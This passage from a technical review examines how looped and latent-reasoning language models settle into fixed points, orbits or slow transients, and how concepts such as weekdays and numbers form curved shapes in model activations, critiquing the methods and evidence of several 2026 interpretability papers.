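If the $n$th repetition of the layers moves the activations a distance of $1/n$, the steps eventually fall below any threshold, but the total distance grows without limit. If each step were instead half as long as the one before, starting from 1, the total would never exceed 2. The ratio between successive steps is therefore more informative than their length. If every later step is at most $q$ times the previous one, for a fixed $q$ below 1, the remaining distance is at most $q/(1-q)$ times the latest step. This bound equals the latest step for $q = 0.5$ and is 99 times as long for $q = 0.99$. With steps of $1/n$, the ratio approaches 1, so no such $q$ exists.

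Dividing the size of an update by the norm of the state can also mislead. A state that starts at the origin and moves one unit in the same direction at each repetition is $n$ units away after $n$ repetitions, so its relative update is $1/n$. After 1,000 repetitions this is 0.1 percent, even though the state has never slowed down.

A second test checks whether the state returns to an earlier value by computing $\lVert s_{i+p}-s_i\rVert$ for different values of $p$. On an orbit of period 3, this distance is zero at $p = 3$, 6 and 9, but not at $p = 1$. Some orbits never repeat exactly. For example, a state that moves around a circle by one radian per step never returns exactly to its starting point, though after 44 steps its distance from that point is less than 1.8 percent of the circle's radius.

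Researchers can restart the model from other initial states to test whether they lead to the same attractor. Two runs can follow the same orbit while being at different points on it, so the researcher should compare each state with the nearest state of the other run. Even if 100 restarts all lead to the same attractor, there may be another. If 3 percent of the possible starts led to a second attractor, 100 random starts would include none of them about 5 percent of the time.

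The fourth test displaces the state by a small distance $d_0$, runs the disturbed and undisturbed copies side by side, and estimates the Lyapunov exponent from the gap:

$$\lambda \approx \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{d_n}{d_0}.$$

If a gap of 0.001 shrinks to 0.00001 in 50 repetitions, $\lambda$ is about −0.09 per repetition. The displacement should cover all the tokens, and the test should be repeated with displacements in several directions, because a state can attract nearby states along some directions and repel them along others.

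| Long-run behavior | Update size | Return after $p$ steps | Small displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracting fixed point | Falls to zero | Distance falls to zero for every $p$ | Shrinks |
| Attracting orbit of period 3 | Stays above zero | Distance falls to zero when $p$ is a multiple of 3 | Shrinks |
| Endless drift | May shrink or stay constant | No return | May persist |
| Chaos | Stays above zero | Near returns only | Grows, then levels off |

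### Fixed points, orbits and sliders

Geiping and colleagues applied PCA to the latent trajectories of all the tokens in a sequence together, then plotted individual tokens on the first six components, in three panels of two components each. Many tokens settled at a point. The token "3" in a math problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette" soon began to orbit, and the orbit was visible in all three panels. The token "wrong" in an unsafe question drifted in a single direction. They call this pattern a slider and suggest that the model could use it to count repetitions. The training objective rewarded only good predictions after a randomly chosen number of repetitions and did not specify any of these shapes.

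They also measured the distance in the full space from each state to the state after 128 repetitions. Convergence was slow for the key words of the unsafe question, and for the token "school" the distance rose and fell. But the distance must be zero at repetition 128, because the state there is being compared with itself. A state that drifts in a straight line at one unit per repetition is 64 units away at repetition 64 and zero units away at 128, which looks like steady convergence. Extending the run to 256 repetitions would reveal the drift. A slowly shrinking spiral can also be mistaken for an orbit. If its radius shrinks by 1 percent per repetition, 28 percent of the radius is left after 128.

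Geiping and colleagues restarted the model from several random states and saw the same orbits, fixed points and drifts. The patterns therefore depend more on the text and the weights than on the random start. But similar shapes do not prove that the runs reach the same states, because random walks also produce similar curves from one run to the next. Measuring the distances between the runs' states would be better evidence.

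The examples were also few and chosen for illustration. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how common each pattern is. They ran 256 GSM8K problems through four models: the one from Geiping and colleagues, Parcae, Ouro, and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to repeat its layers. At every layer of the block, they measured how far the state after each repetition was from the state after 128 repetitions. The state settled quickly in three of the models but kept drifting in Ouro. The vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point, though orbits and other patterns also occurred.

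Blayney and colleagues also proved that when a looped block as a whole reaches a fixed point, the activation after each layer inside it reaches its own fixed point, and these points can differ. Suppose a block has two layers, "add 6" and "halve." Starting from 0, the values are 6, 3, 9, 4.5, 10.5 and 5.25, and they approach an alternation between 12 and 6. A researcher who records after every layer sees an orbit, while one who records once per pass through the block sees 3, 4.5 and 5.25 approach a fixed point at 6. The PCA plot of the converted Llama also shows a closed path that repeats on each pass, although the block as a whole has converged.

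Whether a looped model settles depends partly on its design. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with five random seeds. Most designs settled if the repeated block received the input $e$ again at every repetition, and none did without it. In one of the unstable designs, the cosine similarity between the first layer's activations and their supposed fixed point was high because the norm of the activations grew without bound, which made each update tiny by comparison. This resembles the steady drift described above, and a researcher who checked only cosine similarity would have reported convergence.

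They also measured the largest eigenvalue of the linear part of the update in trained models. Its magnitude was 0.48 in the converted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 in two similar models, so applying this part repeatedly shrinks differences between states. The calculation leaves out attention and the MLPs, which could push states apart again. It therefore only partly explains why these models settle, and the evidence that they do settle comes from the measured distances.

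### Does the oscillation do any work?

An orbit on a plot may be something the model uses to compute, or it may be a leftover oscillation that dies out slowly. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) tested this in two small models built to solve puzzles, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).

Close to a fixed point, the update is nearly linear. Park and Rusch split the displacement from the fixed point into an oscillating part $u$ and a remainder $e$ (not the input $e$ above), which follow

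$$u_{t+1} = S\,u_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = A\,e_t + B\,u_t.$$

The oscillation evolves independently of the remainder. The remainder shrinks at its own rate, through $A$, but the oscillation also affects it, through $B$. In FPRM, $S$ is $-r$, so $u$ changes sign and shrinks by a factor of $r$ at every repetition. In HRM, $u$ spirals inward.

If the oscillation decays more slowly than the remainder would by itself, both decay at the oscillation's rate. Suppose each repetition multiplies the oscillation by 0.95 and would multiply the remainder by 0.7 if there were no oscillation. The remainder would then shrink a thousandfold in about 20 repetitions without the oscillation, but needs roughly 135 with it, because $u$ keeps pushing the remainder away from the fixed point.

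To test this in the real models, they multiplied $u$ once by 1, 0.5 or 0 when a run was close to a solution, left $e$ unchanged, and let the original model continue. In FPRM, the response matched the prediction from the linear equations, including its alternating sign. Removing $u$ made the state settle sooner, by about the predicted number of repetitions, and did not change the answer. HRM's spiral also behaved as predicted. The predictions used only the local equations and the state at the moment of the change, and were not fitted to what followed, so this is strong evidence that the oscillation causes the delay.

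This evidence covers only the last stage of a run. Park and Rusch selected cases in which the oscillation was the slowest part, and the answer had probably settled before they intervened. When they suppressed the oscillation in FPRM before the answer had stabilized, performance fell. Oscillation may therefore help the model find the answer and then only delay settling. But they suppressed the oscillation continuously in the early experiment and removed it only once in the late one, so the experiments differ in more than timing. Removing it once, early in the run, would be a fairer comparison.

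They also built the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner, a model designed so that some movement doesn't affect the answer. It stores numbers in pairs that represent points on a plane, and all of a token's points can rotate together without changing the computation. A raw plot can therefore show a lasting orbit even after everything that affects the answer has converged. For such a model, a researcher has to remove the shared rotation before comparing states, or the full-space tests above will detect movement that has no effect.

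### Slowdowns near almost-correct answers

Even when every starting state leads to the same fixed point, some can take much longer than others to reach it. One cause is a saddle, a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. For example, the rule "halve the first number and increase the second by 10 percent" has a saddle at (0, 0). The state (1, 0.001) approaches it at first, but its second number takes 73 steps to grow past 1. Starting from (1, 0.01), only 0.009 away, it takes 49.

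Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, argue that looped models slow down on hard problems for this reason. They tested four models, each on a different task:

| Model | Task |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR) | Sudoku |
| FPRM | Mazes |
| Parcae, a language model with 140 million parameters | Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle |
| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles |

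For each problem, they chose a starting state $z_0$ and two random perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, and started the model from

$$z(a,b) = z_0 + a\,u + b\,v$$

at every point of a grid of 200 by 200. They colored each of the 40,000 points by the number of repetitions before the model's answer stopped changing. This is a two-dimensional picture too, but it has an advantage over a PCA plot of a path. Every point on it is a real starting state, and the full model ran from each one, so the analysis discards nothing.

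The pictures were smooth for easy problems and intricate for hard ones, with long and short waiting times side by side. Lai and colleagues call them basins, but they excluded any slice in which fewer than 90 percent of the starts reached the model's final answer. Most of the slices they analyzed therefore lie largely in a single basin in the usual sense, and the colors show differences in waiting time within it.

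To measure each picture's complexity, they cut it into small boxes and computed the entropy of the waiting times in each box, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of starts with the $i$-th waiting time. The entropy is 0 if all the starts in a box take 8 repetitions, and 0.69 if half take 8 and half take 15. The average entropy rose strongly with the number of repetitions a problem needed. Some of this increase could occur simply because a wider range of times allows a higher entropy. If all the times lie between 2 and 4, the entropy can't exceed $\ln 3$, or 1.10, but if they range from 5 to 24, it can reach 3.00.

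A different measure asks how the share $f$ of nearby pairs with different waiting times depends on the distance $\varepsilon$ between them:

$$f(\varepsilon) \sim \varepsilon^{\alpha}.$$

Ordinary smooth boundaries have $\alpha = 1$, so specifying the starting point ten times more precisely makes the uncertain share ten times smaller. When $\alpha = 0.3$, the same improvement only halves it. Lai and colleagues computed $\alpha$ for the whole collection over a narrow range of separations, one to five grid points, but they also magnified individual examples. Some models' boundaries stayed equally complex at every scale, while others were "slim fractals" that become simpler under magnification, so the word "fractal" in the paper's title is strictly correct for only some of the models.

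They attribute the complexity to transient chaos, in which nearby runs separate for a while before all of them settle. On a PCA plot of two Sudoku runs that started close together, one went straight to the solution while the other made a long detour. Decoding the state on the detour gave a nearly correct grid with repeated digits. In mazes, the corresponding states were dead ends.

A run could pass through almost-right answers on its way to the right one without a saddle, so these examples do not prove that a saddle is responsible. Lai and colleagues also measured how far the decoded answers separated between runs with neighboring starting points, and found greater separation when the model switched answers more often. But they computed both quantities from decoded answers, and a run that switches often has more chances to differ from its neighbor. The waiting times also depend on decoded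 answers, which can stay fixed while the state keeps moving, or change when the state moves slightly across a boundary.

An experiment with a small model is more convincing because it examines the state directly. Lai and colleagues trained a looped transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns modulo 3, which allows $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible answers. Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong answers, and small displacements of the state shrank. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers became unstable saddle points. The model began to reach the right answer, often after lingering near a wrong one, and small displacements now grew for a time. This growth came only from unknowns that require several steps of elimination, not from those that follow by direct substitution.

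Lai and colleagues conclude that hard problems inevitably cause slowdowns in modern AI models. Their experiments support a narrower claim about small looped models working on puzzles. Parcae was the only pretrained language model they tested, and none of the models wrote out its reasoning.

### A maze plot with colored regions

A plot can also have a background showing which answer the model would give in each area. Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) made one in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* for EqR on a maze of 30 by 30 cells. They ran the model for 512 repetitions, giving 513 states including the random start. The part of the state that determines the answer has 128 numbers for each of the 900 cells, or 115,200 in all. They fitted PCA to these 513 states and plotted them on the first two components, which held 77.0 percent of the variance. The path ends up in a loop that passes back and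 forth between a green region of correct answers and a red region of incorrect ones.

To color the background, they laid a grid of 400 by 260 points over the plot and mapped each point back to a full state $\hat{x}$ of 115,200 numbers, with every component except the first two set to its average. They then applied the model's prediction head, the final step that turns a state into an answer, and colored a point green only if all 900 cells of the answer were correct. The color under a dot is therefore computed from an artificial state, which generally differs from the model's actual state on all the other components.

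For this model, the difference is easy to write down, because the prediction head is linear. Let $w$ be the weights for the correct label of one cell minus those for the incorrect label. The model gets the cell right if $w \cdot x$ is positive, and for a real state $x$,

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot \hat{x} + w\cdot(x-\hat{x}).$$

The background shows only the sign of the first term. If that term is 0.4 and the omitted components contribute −0.9, the total is −0.5. The dot then lies on green for this cell, but the model gets the cell wrong. One wrong cell out of 900 makes the whole answer incorrect.

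The plot leaves out 23 percent of the variance, so a real state's typical distance from the plane is $\sqrt{0.23}$, or 48 percent, of its typical distance from the average. The 77.0 percent that the plot captures includes variance from the path out of the random start, so the two axes may describe the final loop better or worse than that figure suggests. The outline of the green region also partly reflects the choice of prediction head. A linear head gives each cell a straight boundary on the plane, so the region where all 900 cells are correct cannot have a dent or a hole.

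Inui and colleagues acknowledge that the background is only approximate, and they checked it by applying the prediction head to each of the 513 real states. The answers did alternate repeatedly between correct and incorrect, so the alternation is real even though the drawn boundary is not exact. Anyone who colors a background this way should also color the dots by the model's actual predictions.

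Across the whole test set, they classified a run as fixed if every number changed by less than 5 percent of the largest number in each of the last 64 repetitions. This criterion is fairly loose, because a number that moved by 4 percent of the maximum each time could go from one extreme to the other in 50 repetitions and still meet it. The criterion also ignores a second part of EqR's state, which the prediction head does not read. They say the label describes the measured interval and does not prove a fixed point.

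By this criterion, 14.7 percent of EqR's maze runs were not fixed, and the answer was still changing over the last 64 repetitions in 83.0 percent of those runs. Of the fixed runs, 98.5 percent kept the right answer and the rest kept a wrong one.

As a remedy, they propose averaging the prediction head's outputs over all the states of a run instead of using the last one. In one version trained this way, about half of the maze runs were not fixed, though that share varied widely between the three training runs. Of the runs that were not fixed, 97.5 percent kept the right answer. Averaging makes the answer stable almost automatically, because the last of 512 states has a weight of only 1/512. But it does not make the answer right, so this result shows that a model can solve a maze reliably while its state keeps moving.

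### Settling on a wrong answer

A state can also converge perfectly to a mistake. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, studied such failures in TRM, using six kinds of puzzle. They tried to rescue failed runs by repeating the update more often, by adding random disturbances to the state, and by changing the input. These are their accuracies when a checker could accept a valid answer from any point in the search:

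| Method | Sudoku | Mazes | Tapa, a shading puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TRM | 86.0% | 91.6% | 72.8% |
| Many more repetitions | 98.2% | 91.6% | 75.4% |
| Random disturbances | 98.3% | 92.4% | 76.4% |
| Changed input | 99.94% | 100.0% | 95.9% |

On mazes, extra repetitions did not raise the average accuracy. We would expect this if the failed runs had settled at wrong fixed points with basins too wide for the disturbances to push them out. The accuracies alone can't establish this, because a run that circles forever among wrong answers would also fail. TRM's state has one part that represents the current answer and another that supports the computation. Its decoder reads only the first, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the whole state has converged. To demonstrate a wrong attractor, a researcher has to displace both parts and check that both return.

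Unlike disturbing the state, changing the input can remove an attractor, because the input is part of the update rule. The signed square-root rule from the first section has attractors at 1 and −1. If the rule also adds an input of 0.5 at each step, the attractor at −1 disappears. A state that starts at −1 then moves to −0.5, −0.21, 0.04 and 0.71, and eventually settles at 1.87. Under the original rule, a state displaced slightly from −1 would return to −1.

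Shi and colleagues changed the input by filling in some cells with tentative guesses, or by restating the puzzle in an equivalent form and translating the answer back. Each attempt restarted from the original starting state. They showed mathematically that changing the input can remove a wrong attracting fixed point, and confirmed this with computer-assisted proofs for small models trained on 4-by-4 Sudoku grids. Those proofs vary the input continuously, whereas the search makes discrete changes such as entering a digit. They are rigorous evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that it explains every puzzle the search rescued. In further experiments, changing the input also redirected runs that started from the same state.

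### Six steps of latent reasoning

Some language models reason in steps without writing the steps out as text. COCONUT, for example, feeds the final activation for one position back in as the input for the next. Each step uses the same weights but also adds a position that later steps can read through attention, so the activation is again only part of the state.

*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compares COCONUT with CODI, which learns hidden steps from a version of itself that writes its reasoning out. Both models are based on the smallest GPT-2 and took six hidden steps on GSM8K problems. The paper describes CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system.

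Six states are too few for either description, since they contain only five moves. The measure of stability is also weaker than its name, "Lyapunov sensitivity," suggests. It compares the lengths of successive moves in a single run instead of tracking the gap between two runs:

$$\lambda(t) = \ln\frac{\lVert z_{t+1}-z_t\rVert}{\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

This ratio is negative for steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so these steps would count as converging even though their total distance has no limit.

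The evidence that COCONUT is unstable comes mostly from a sharp positive value at the third step. But the calculation at $t = 3$ divides by the length of the move from the second state to the third, which was unusually short. Moves of length 10, 2 and 10 would give values of −1.61 and then +1.61 even if the model's response to a disturbance stayed the same. Duraipandian and colleagues interpret the short move as possible premature convergence and the positive value as exploration, but both may reflect the same short move.

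CODI's states form two tight groups on a projection, and its successive moves tend to point in opposite directions. This would fit states that alternate between two regions, but six states allow only about three visits to each. The paper computes its measures in the full space and notes that shrinking steps do not imply a correct answer. In a test closer to the standard one, it also adds noise to the input embeddings and tracks the distance from the undisturbed run. Like the experiment of Jaca and colleagues, this changes the question itself, which the model can read again at every step. Disturbing one hidden state and leaving the question unchanged would be a better test of attraction, but it would need more than six steps, and these models may not behave normally when run for more steps than they were trained to take.

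## Checking a shape by changing the activations

A shape on a plot is relevant to the model's computation if the output depends on where the activation lies along the shape. Researchers test this by moving an activation along the shape while the model runs and checking whether the output changes to match the new position. Unlike the displacement experiments on attractors, which tested whether an activation returns after a push, this test requires the push to last long enough to affect the output. The best-studied example is the days of the week, which form a circle in the activations of several language models.

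### The weekday circle

Engels and colleagues described the weekday circle in *Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear* (2024), when much of the field treated a concept as a single direction in the full activation space. They also found a circle for the months. As an early causal test, they wrote points on the weekday circle into a model's activations. They reported that phrases for earlier or later times of day shifted a day toward its neighbors, which suggested a continuous ring. Experiments in 2026 confirmed the circle but changed the explanation of what it does.

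*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the circle to the training text, in which "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days. A circle could therefore reflect word statistics even if the model never used it.

The post summarizes a paper by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They constructed the circle in Llama 3.1 8B.

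1. Ask 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", one for each combination of seven days and seven offsets.
2. Record the last token's activation at layer 28 and apply PCA, keeping up to 64 components.
3. Average the activations of all the questions with the same correct answer, which gives seven points.
4. Compute each point's angle on the first two components, and draw a smooth closed curve through the seven points in order of angle.

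The third step combines, for example, "two days after Monday" and "four days after Saturday," because both answers are Wednesday. The last step gives a closed loop for almost any seven points, so the loop itself is weak evidence. The order of the days is better evidence, because seven points can be arranged around a loop in 6!/2 = 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, and unrelated points would have only a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar.

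The result still depends on the researcher's choice of concept and examples. The 49 questions differ only in their days and numbers, so little else can affect the leading components. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, combined the seven days with 22 clock times in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first component mostly varied with the time, and the days formed their circle on the second and third, so a plot of the first two components would have shown the circle edge-on.

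The question a model is asked can also change the shape. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared several candidate shapes, including circles, lines and clusters. For each shape, they computed the distances the points would have on it, fitted a linear projection to reproduce those distances as closely as possible, and measured the fit on held-out activations. In three small models, a circle fit calendar dates best when the models were asked who did something first, but clusters fit best when they were asked about seasons. Because the question came after the dates, any change of shape must have arisen at later tokens.

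### Straight lines and curves

If two points on a circle of radius 1 are 120 degrees apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them is cos 60°, or 0.5, from the center, where no real day lies. The midpoint of the arc between them is still at a distance of 1. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced, neighbors are 51.4 degrees apart, and the straight-line midpoint is about 0.90 from the center for days one apart, 0.62 for days two apart, and 0.22 for days three apart.

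| Days apart | Line's midpoint to center | Line's midpoint to nearest day | Arc's midpoint to nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Between neighboring days, the line and the arc almost coincide, and the line's midpoint is slightly closer to a real day than the arc's midpoint is. The paths differ clearly only for days farther apart. From Monday to Thursday, for example, the arc runs through Tuesday and Wednesday, while the line passes close to the center.

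Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two paths for every pair of days. If $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the average activations for two days, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are their angles, and $s$ turns an angle into a point on the fitted curve, the paths are

$$(1-t)\,h_a + t\,h_b \qquad\text{and}\qquad s\big((1-t)\,\theta_a + t\,\theta_b\big),$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. At 50 points along each path, they replaced the last token's activation at layer 28, let the remaining layers run and recorded the probability of each day. They averaged the results over 16 questions.

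Probability moved from each day to the next in calendar order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbors along the line. In some tasks, tokens unrelated to the concept became more probable near the middle of the line than any answer of the correct type.

To measure the difference, they fitted a second curve through the model's average output for each day, and calculated how far the outputs strayed from it. Their distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

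$$D = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. The score adds up the distance to the nearest point on the output curve over all 50 points.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far on the line as on the curve. For weekdays, however, both totals are small. If normal outputs put nearly all the probability on one day, an even mixture of Monday and Thursday adds about 0.35 at a single point, so the line's total of 0.93 amounts to fewer than three such points out of 50. The score also doesn't account for order, so a path that jumped directly from a normal Monday output to a normal Thursday output would score close to zero.

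The straight-line method also replaces the whole activation, while the curve method replaces only the part within the 64 components and keeps the rest of the question's own activation. This difference could favor the curve, but it can't explain the weekday result. After centering, the 49 weekday activations span at most 48 dimensions, so the curve method has nothing to keep. The difference could matter more for ages, where there were 909 questions.

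A third path, made of straight segments from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, would help show why the curve does better. By the geometry above, it would stay about as close to real days as the curve does. If its outputs were similar to the curve's, the curve's advantage would come from passing through the days in order, and its exact shape between them would matter little.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, then used an optimizer, starting from the straight line, to find activations that would produce those outputs. The search did not use the fitted activation curve, yet the resulting paths bent toward it. Their $R^2$ with the curve was between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is stronger evidence than the forward test, although the measure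 ignores movement in directions in which the fitted curve does not extend.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two weekday curves. This adds little evidence, because any two curves that pass through the days in the same order at roughly equal spacing will have similar distances along them.

### How the model finds the answer

The steering test shows that the last few layers turn positions on the circle into the right days, but not how the model arrives at a position when it answers a question normally. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied this step in the same model in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found that the model adds ordinary numbers instead of moving around the circle of days or months, which they had expected it might do. For "What month is six months after August?", it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

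The addition does use circles, but they represent numbers. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ lies at an angle of $360n/T$ degrees. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 6 lies at 216 degrees and 8 at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, where 14 lies. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the corresponding sums on two other circles:

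| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These three circles cannot distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, so the larger periods are needed. Even all six cannot distinguish 14 from 114.

Several experiments link the circles to the calculation. Feucht and colleagues searched for a subspace of 8 or 16 dimensions that carries the sum at layer 18. When they copied its contents from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. The procedure recovered the correct sum in 63 percent of cases even for month questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October." Many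 of the model's errors therefore seem to arise when it converts the sum back into a month.

A search of this kind can find a way to change the output that the model does not normally use, but evidence from individual neurons makes that less likely here. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2 percent of its neurons, that write to the subspace. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons also fall into groups, and each group writes to the circle for one period.

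Steering along the number circles changed the answers as predicted, but only after Feucht and colleagues made the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete. The study also covers only one model and only questions that require addition. The researchers do not explain how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum appears. The circle at layer 28 that Wurgaft and colleagues used therefore probably represents an answer the model has already computed. A researcher who saw only that circle might wrongly conclude that the model calculates by moving around it, and steering along the circle would seem to confirm that conclusion.

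### Is there anything between the days?

A curve through seven averages includes the points between them, where the researcher has no data. If the ring is continuous, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent something, such as midnight or uncertainty about which day is right. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and ran further checks in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the activation of the day's token around the ring at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between, so it changed in seven steps over a full circuit. They also computed the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 at many points on and around the ring, to see how strongly layer 28 responds to small changes at layer 2. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these areas of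 low sensitivity extended inward and outward from the ring like spokes. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity around activations that occur naturally, so Gupta and colleagues interpret the gaps between days as places where the model's activations do not normally lie.

When they steered at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, the output changed more smoothly. The two results are compatible because, near the end of the model, an activation between two days can split the probability between two words even if earlier layers have no intermediate state.

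The steps could come from the words themselves, since the output vocabulary has a token for Monday and one for Tuesday but nothing in between. The sentences Gupta and colleagues used reduce this problem, because names of days received only about 2 percent of the probability where they measured the output, compared with 74 percent for the questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues. Excluding the names of days from the output weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

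They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. On a continuous ring with each day centered on noon, midnight should lie about 26 degrees from the center of the day. Clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy," caused shifts of similar size. A steering test also gave no evidence of a continuous ring. After the prompt "The train leaves on Wednesday at around," moving the activation partway toward the next or previous day had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving it the same distance off the ring, in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

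Sentences that were uncertain about the day did not fill the gaps either. In sentences of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," the activation mainly moved along the spokes instead of from one day to the next. Gupta and colleagues also collected nearly 50,000 short excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day, and found that the activations formed seven clusters. This test is less informative than the one with uncertain sentences, where they recorded the activation at the final period. In the web text they recorded it at the name itself, where seven different words could be expected to give seven clusters.

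Despite these results, the circle still has meaning, because the days lie in calendar order and the steering experiments show that this order affects the output. But the researcher added the smooth line in the plot.

### Curves broken into features

Researchers usually find a weekday circle by searching for one specifically. They can also search for structure without choosing a concept first, using a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions called features. If the autoencoder learned one feature for each day, it could rebuild every weekday activation accurately, but someone reading the features one at a time would see seven separate labels and miss the circle.

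Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this outcome shattering. In the opposite case, compact capture, a small group of features is active for every day and serves as a coordinate system for the whole circle. Dilution falls between the two, with many overlapping features that each cover part of the curve. All three outcomes occurred on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Which one occurred depended on how many features the autoencoder could use at once.

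Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders typically diluted a shape, using many more features to represent it than the number of dimensions it occupied. For temperature, one feature responded to cold weather at one end of the curve and another to extreme heat at the other. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

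Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by their patterns of activity to recover whole shapes. After accounting for how often each feature is active overall, they grouped features that tend to be active at the same time, or where one is consistently inactive when the other is active. Grouping features that point in similar directions worked less well, because features covering different parts of one curve may not point in similar directions. Grouping by activity recovered known shapes for temperature, color and political bias, and a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

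Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of recovery as an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to several things at once. It also can't settle the dispute over the weekday ring, because we would expect features that each respond to one day from either a continuous ring divided into pieces or seven separate states. Bhalla and colleagues are also cautious about the word "manifold," which they call partly a convention and "partly hope."

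### Other concepts and independent tests

The tasks in *Manifold Steering* are unusually well suited to the method. Days, months, letters and ages have a known order, and the model's next token names the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues needed the order to fit some of their curves and the next-token output to check them. They extended the method to a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words that the model learned from a long prompt, where moving along one dimension of the fitted surface had little effect on the other. But they also knew the grid's structure in advance. They acknowledge that they have not tested concepts such as refusal and flattery, whose effects would appear over whole passages instead of in a single token.

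Steering along a curve may offer no advantage for some concepts. *PersonaManifold* (2026) steers models between personas, which have no natural cycle. Where the surface containing the personas is nearly flat, the straight path almost coincides with the path along the surface. But when two personas are far apart on a curved part, the straight path crosses regions without any observed personas, and the output becomes incoherent. The paper predicts which case applies from the ratio of the distance along the surface to the straight distance. On the evenly spaced weekday circle, this ratio is 1.03 for neighboring days and 1.38 for days three apart.

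A learned surface can also lead to the correct endpoint along a path that doesn't match the model's outputs. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which builds on the work of Wurgaft and colleagues, finds that this mismatch appears as the number of classes grows. A test that checks only the final answer would miss it.

Studies of "belief manifolds" fit the continuous picture better because the activation tracks a continuous quantity, such as the model's estimate of an average. Points between the recorded ones therefore have a clear meaning. Wurgaft and colleagues cite one such study, by Sarfati and others, as evidence that straight-line steering can shift the average of a model's predictions while disturbing other properties of the distribution. That study shares several authors with *Manifold Steering*, so it is not an independent test.

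Tiblias and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, provide independent evidence by adding noise to the subspaces in which they had found shapes for dates, times and durations. The models' reasoning got worse, while the same amount of noise in random subspaces had a negligible effect. This shows that the models use information in those subspaces, but the control is weak because a few random directions among thousands will rarely overlap with anything important. Noise along unrelated directions with equally high variance would be a stricter comparison. The test also provides little evidence about shape, since noise would disrupt information stored on a line or in clusters just as it would on a circle.

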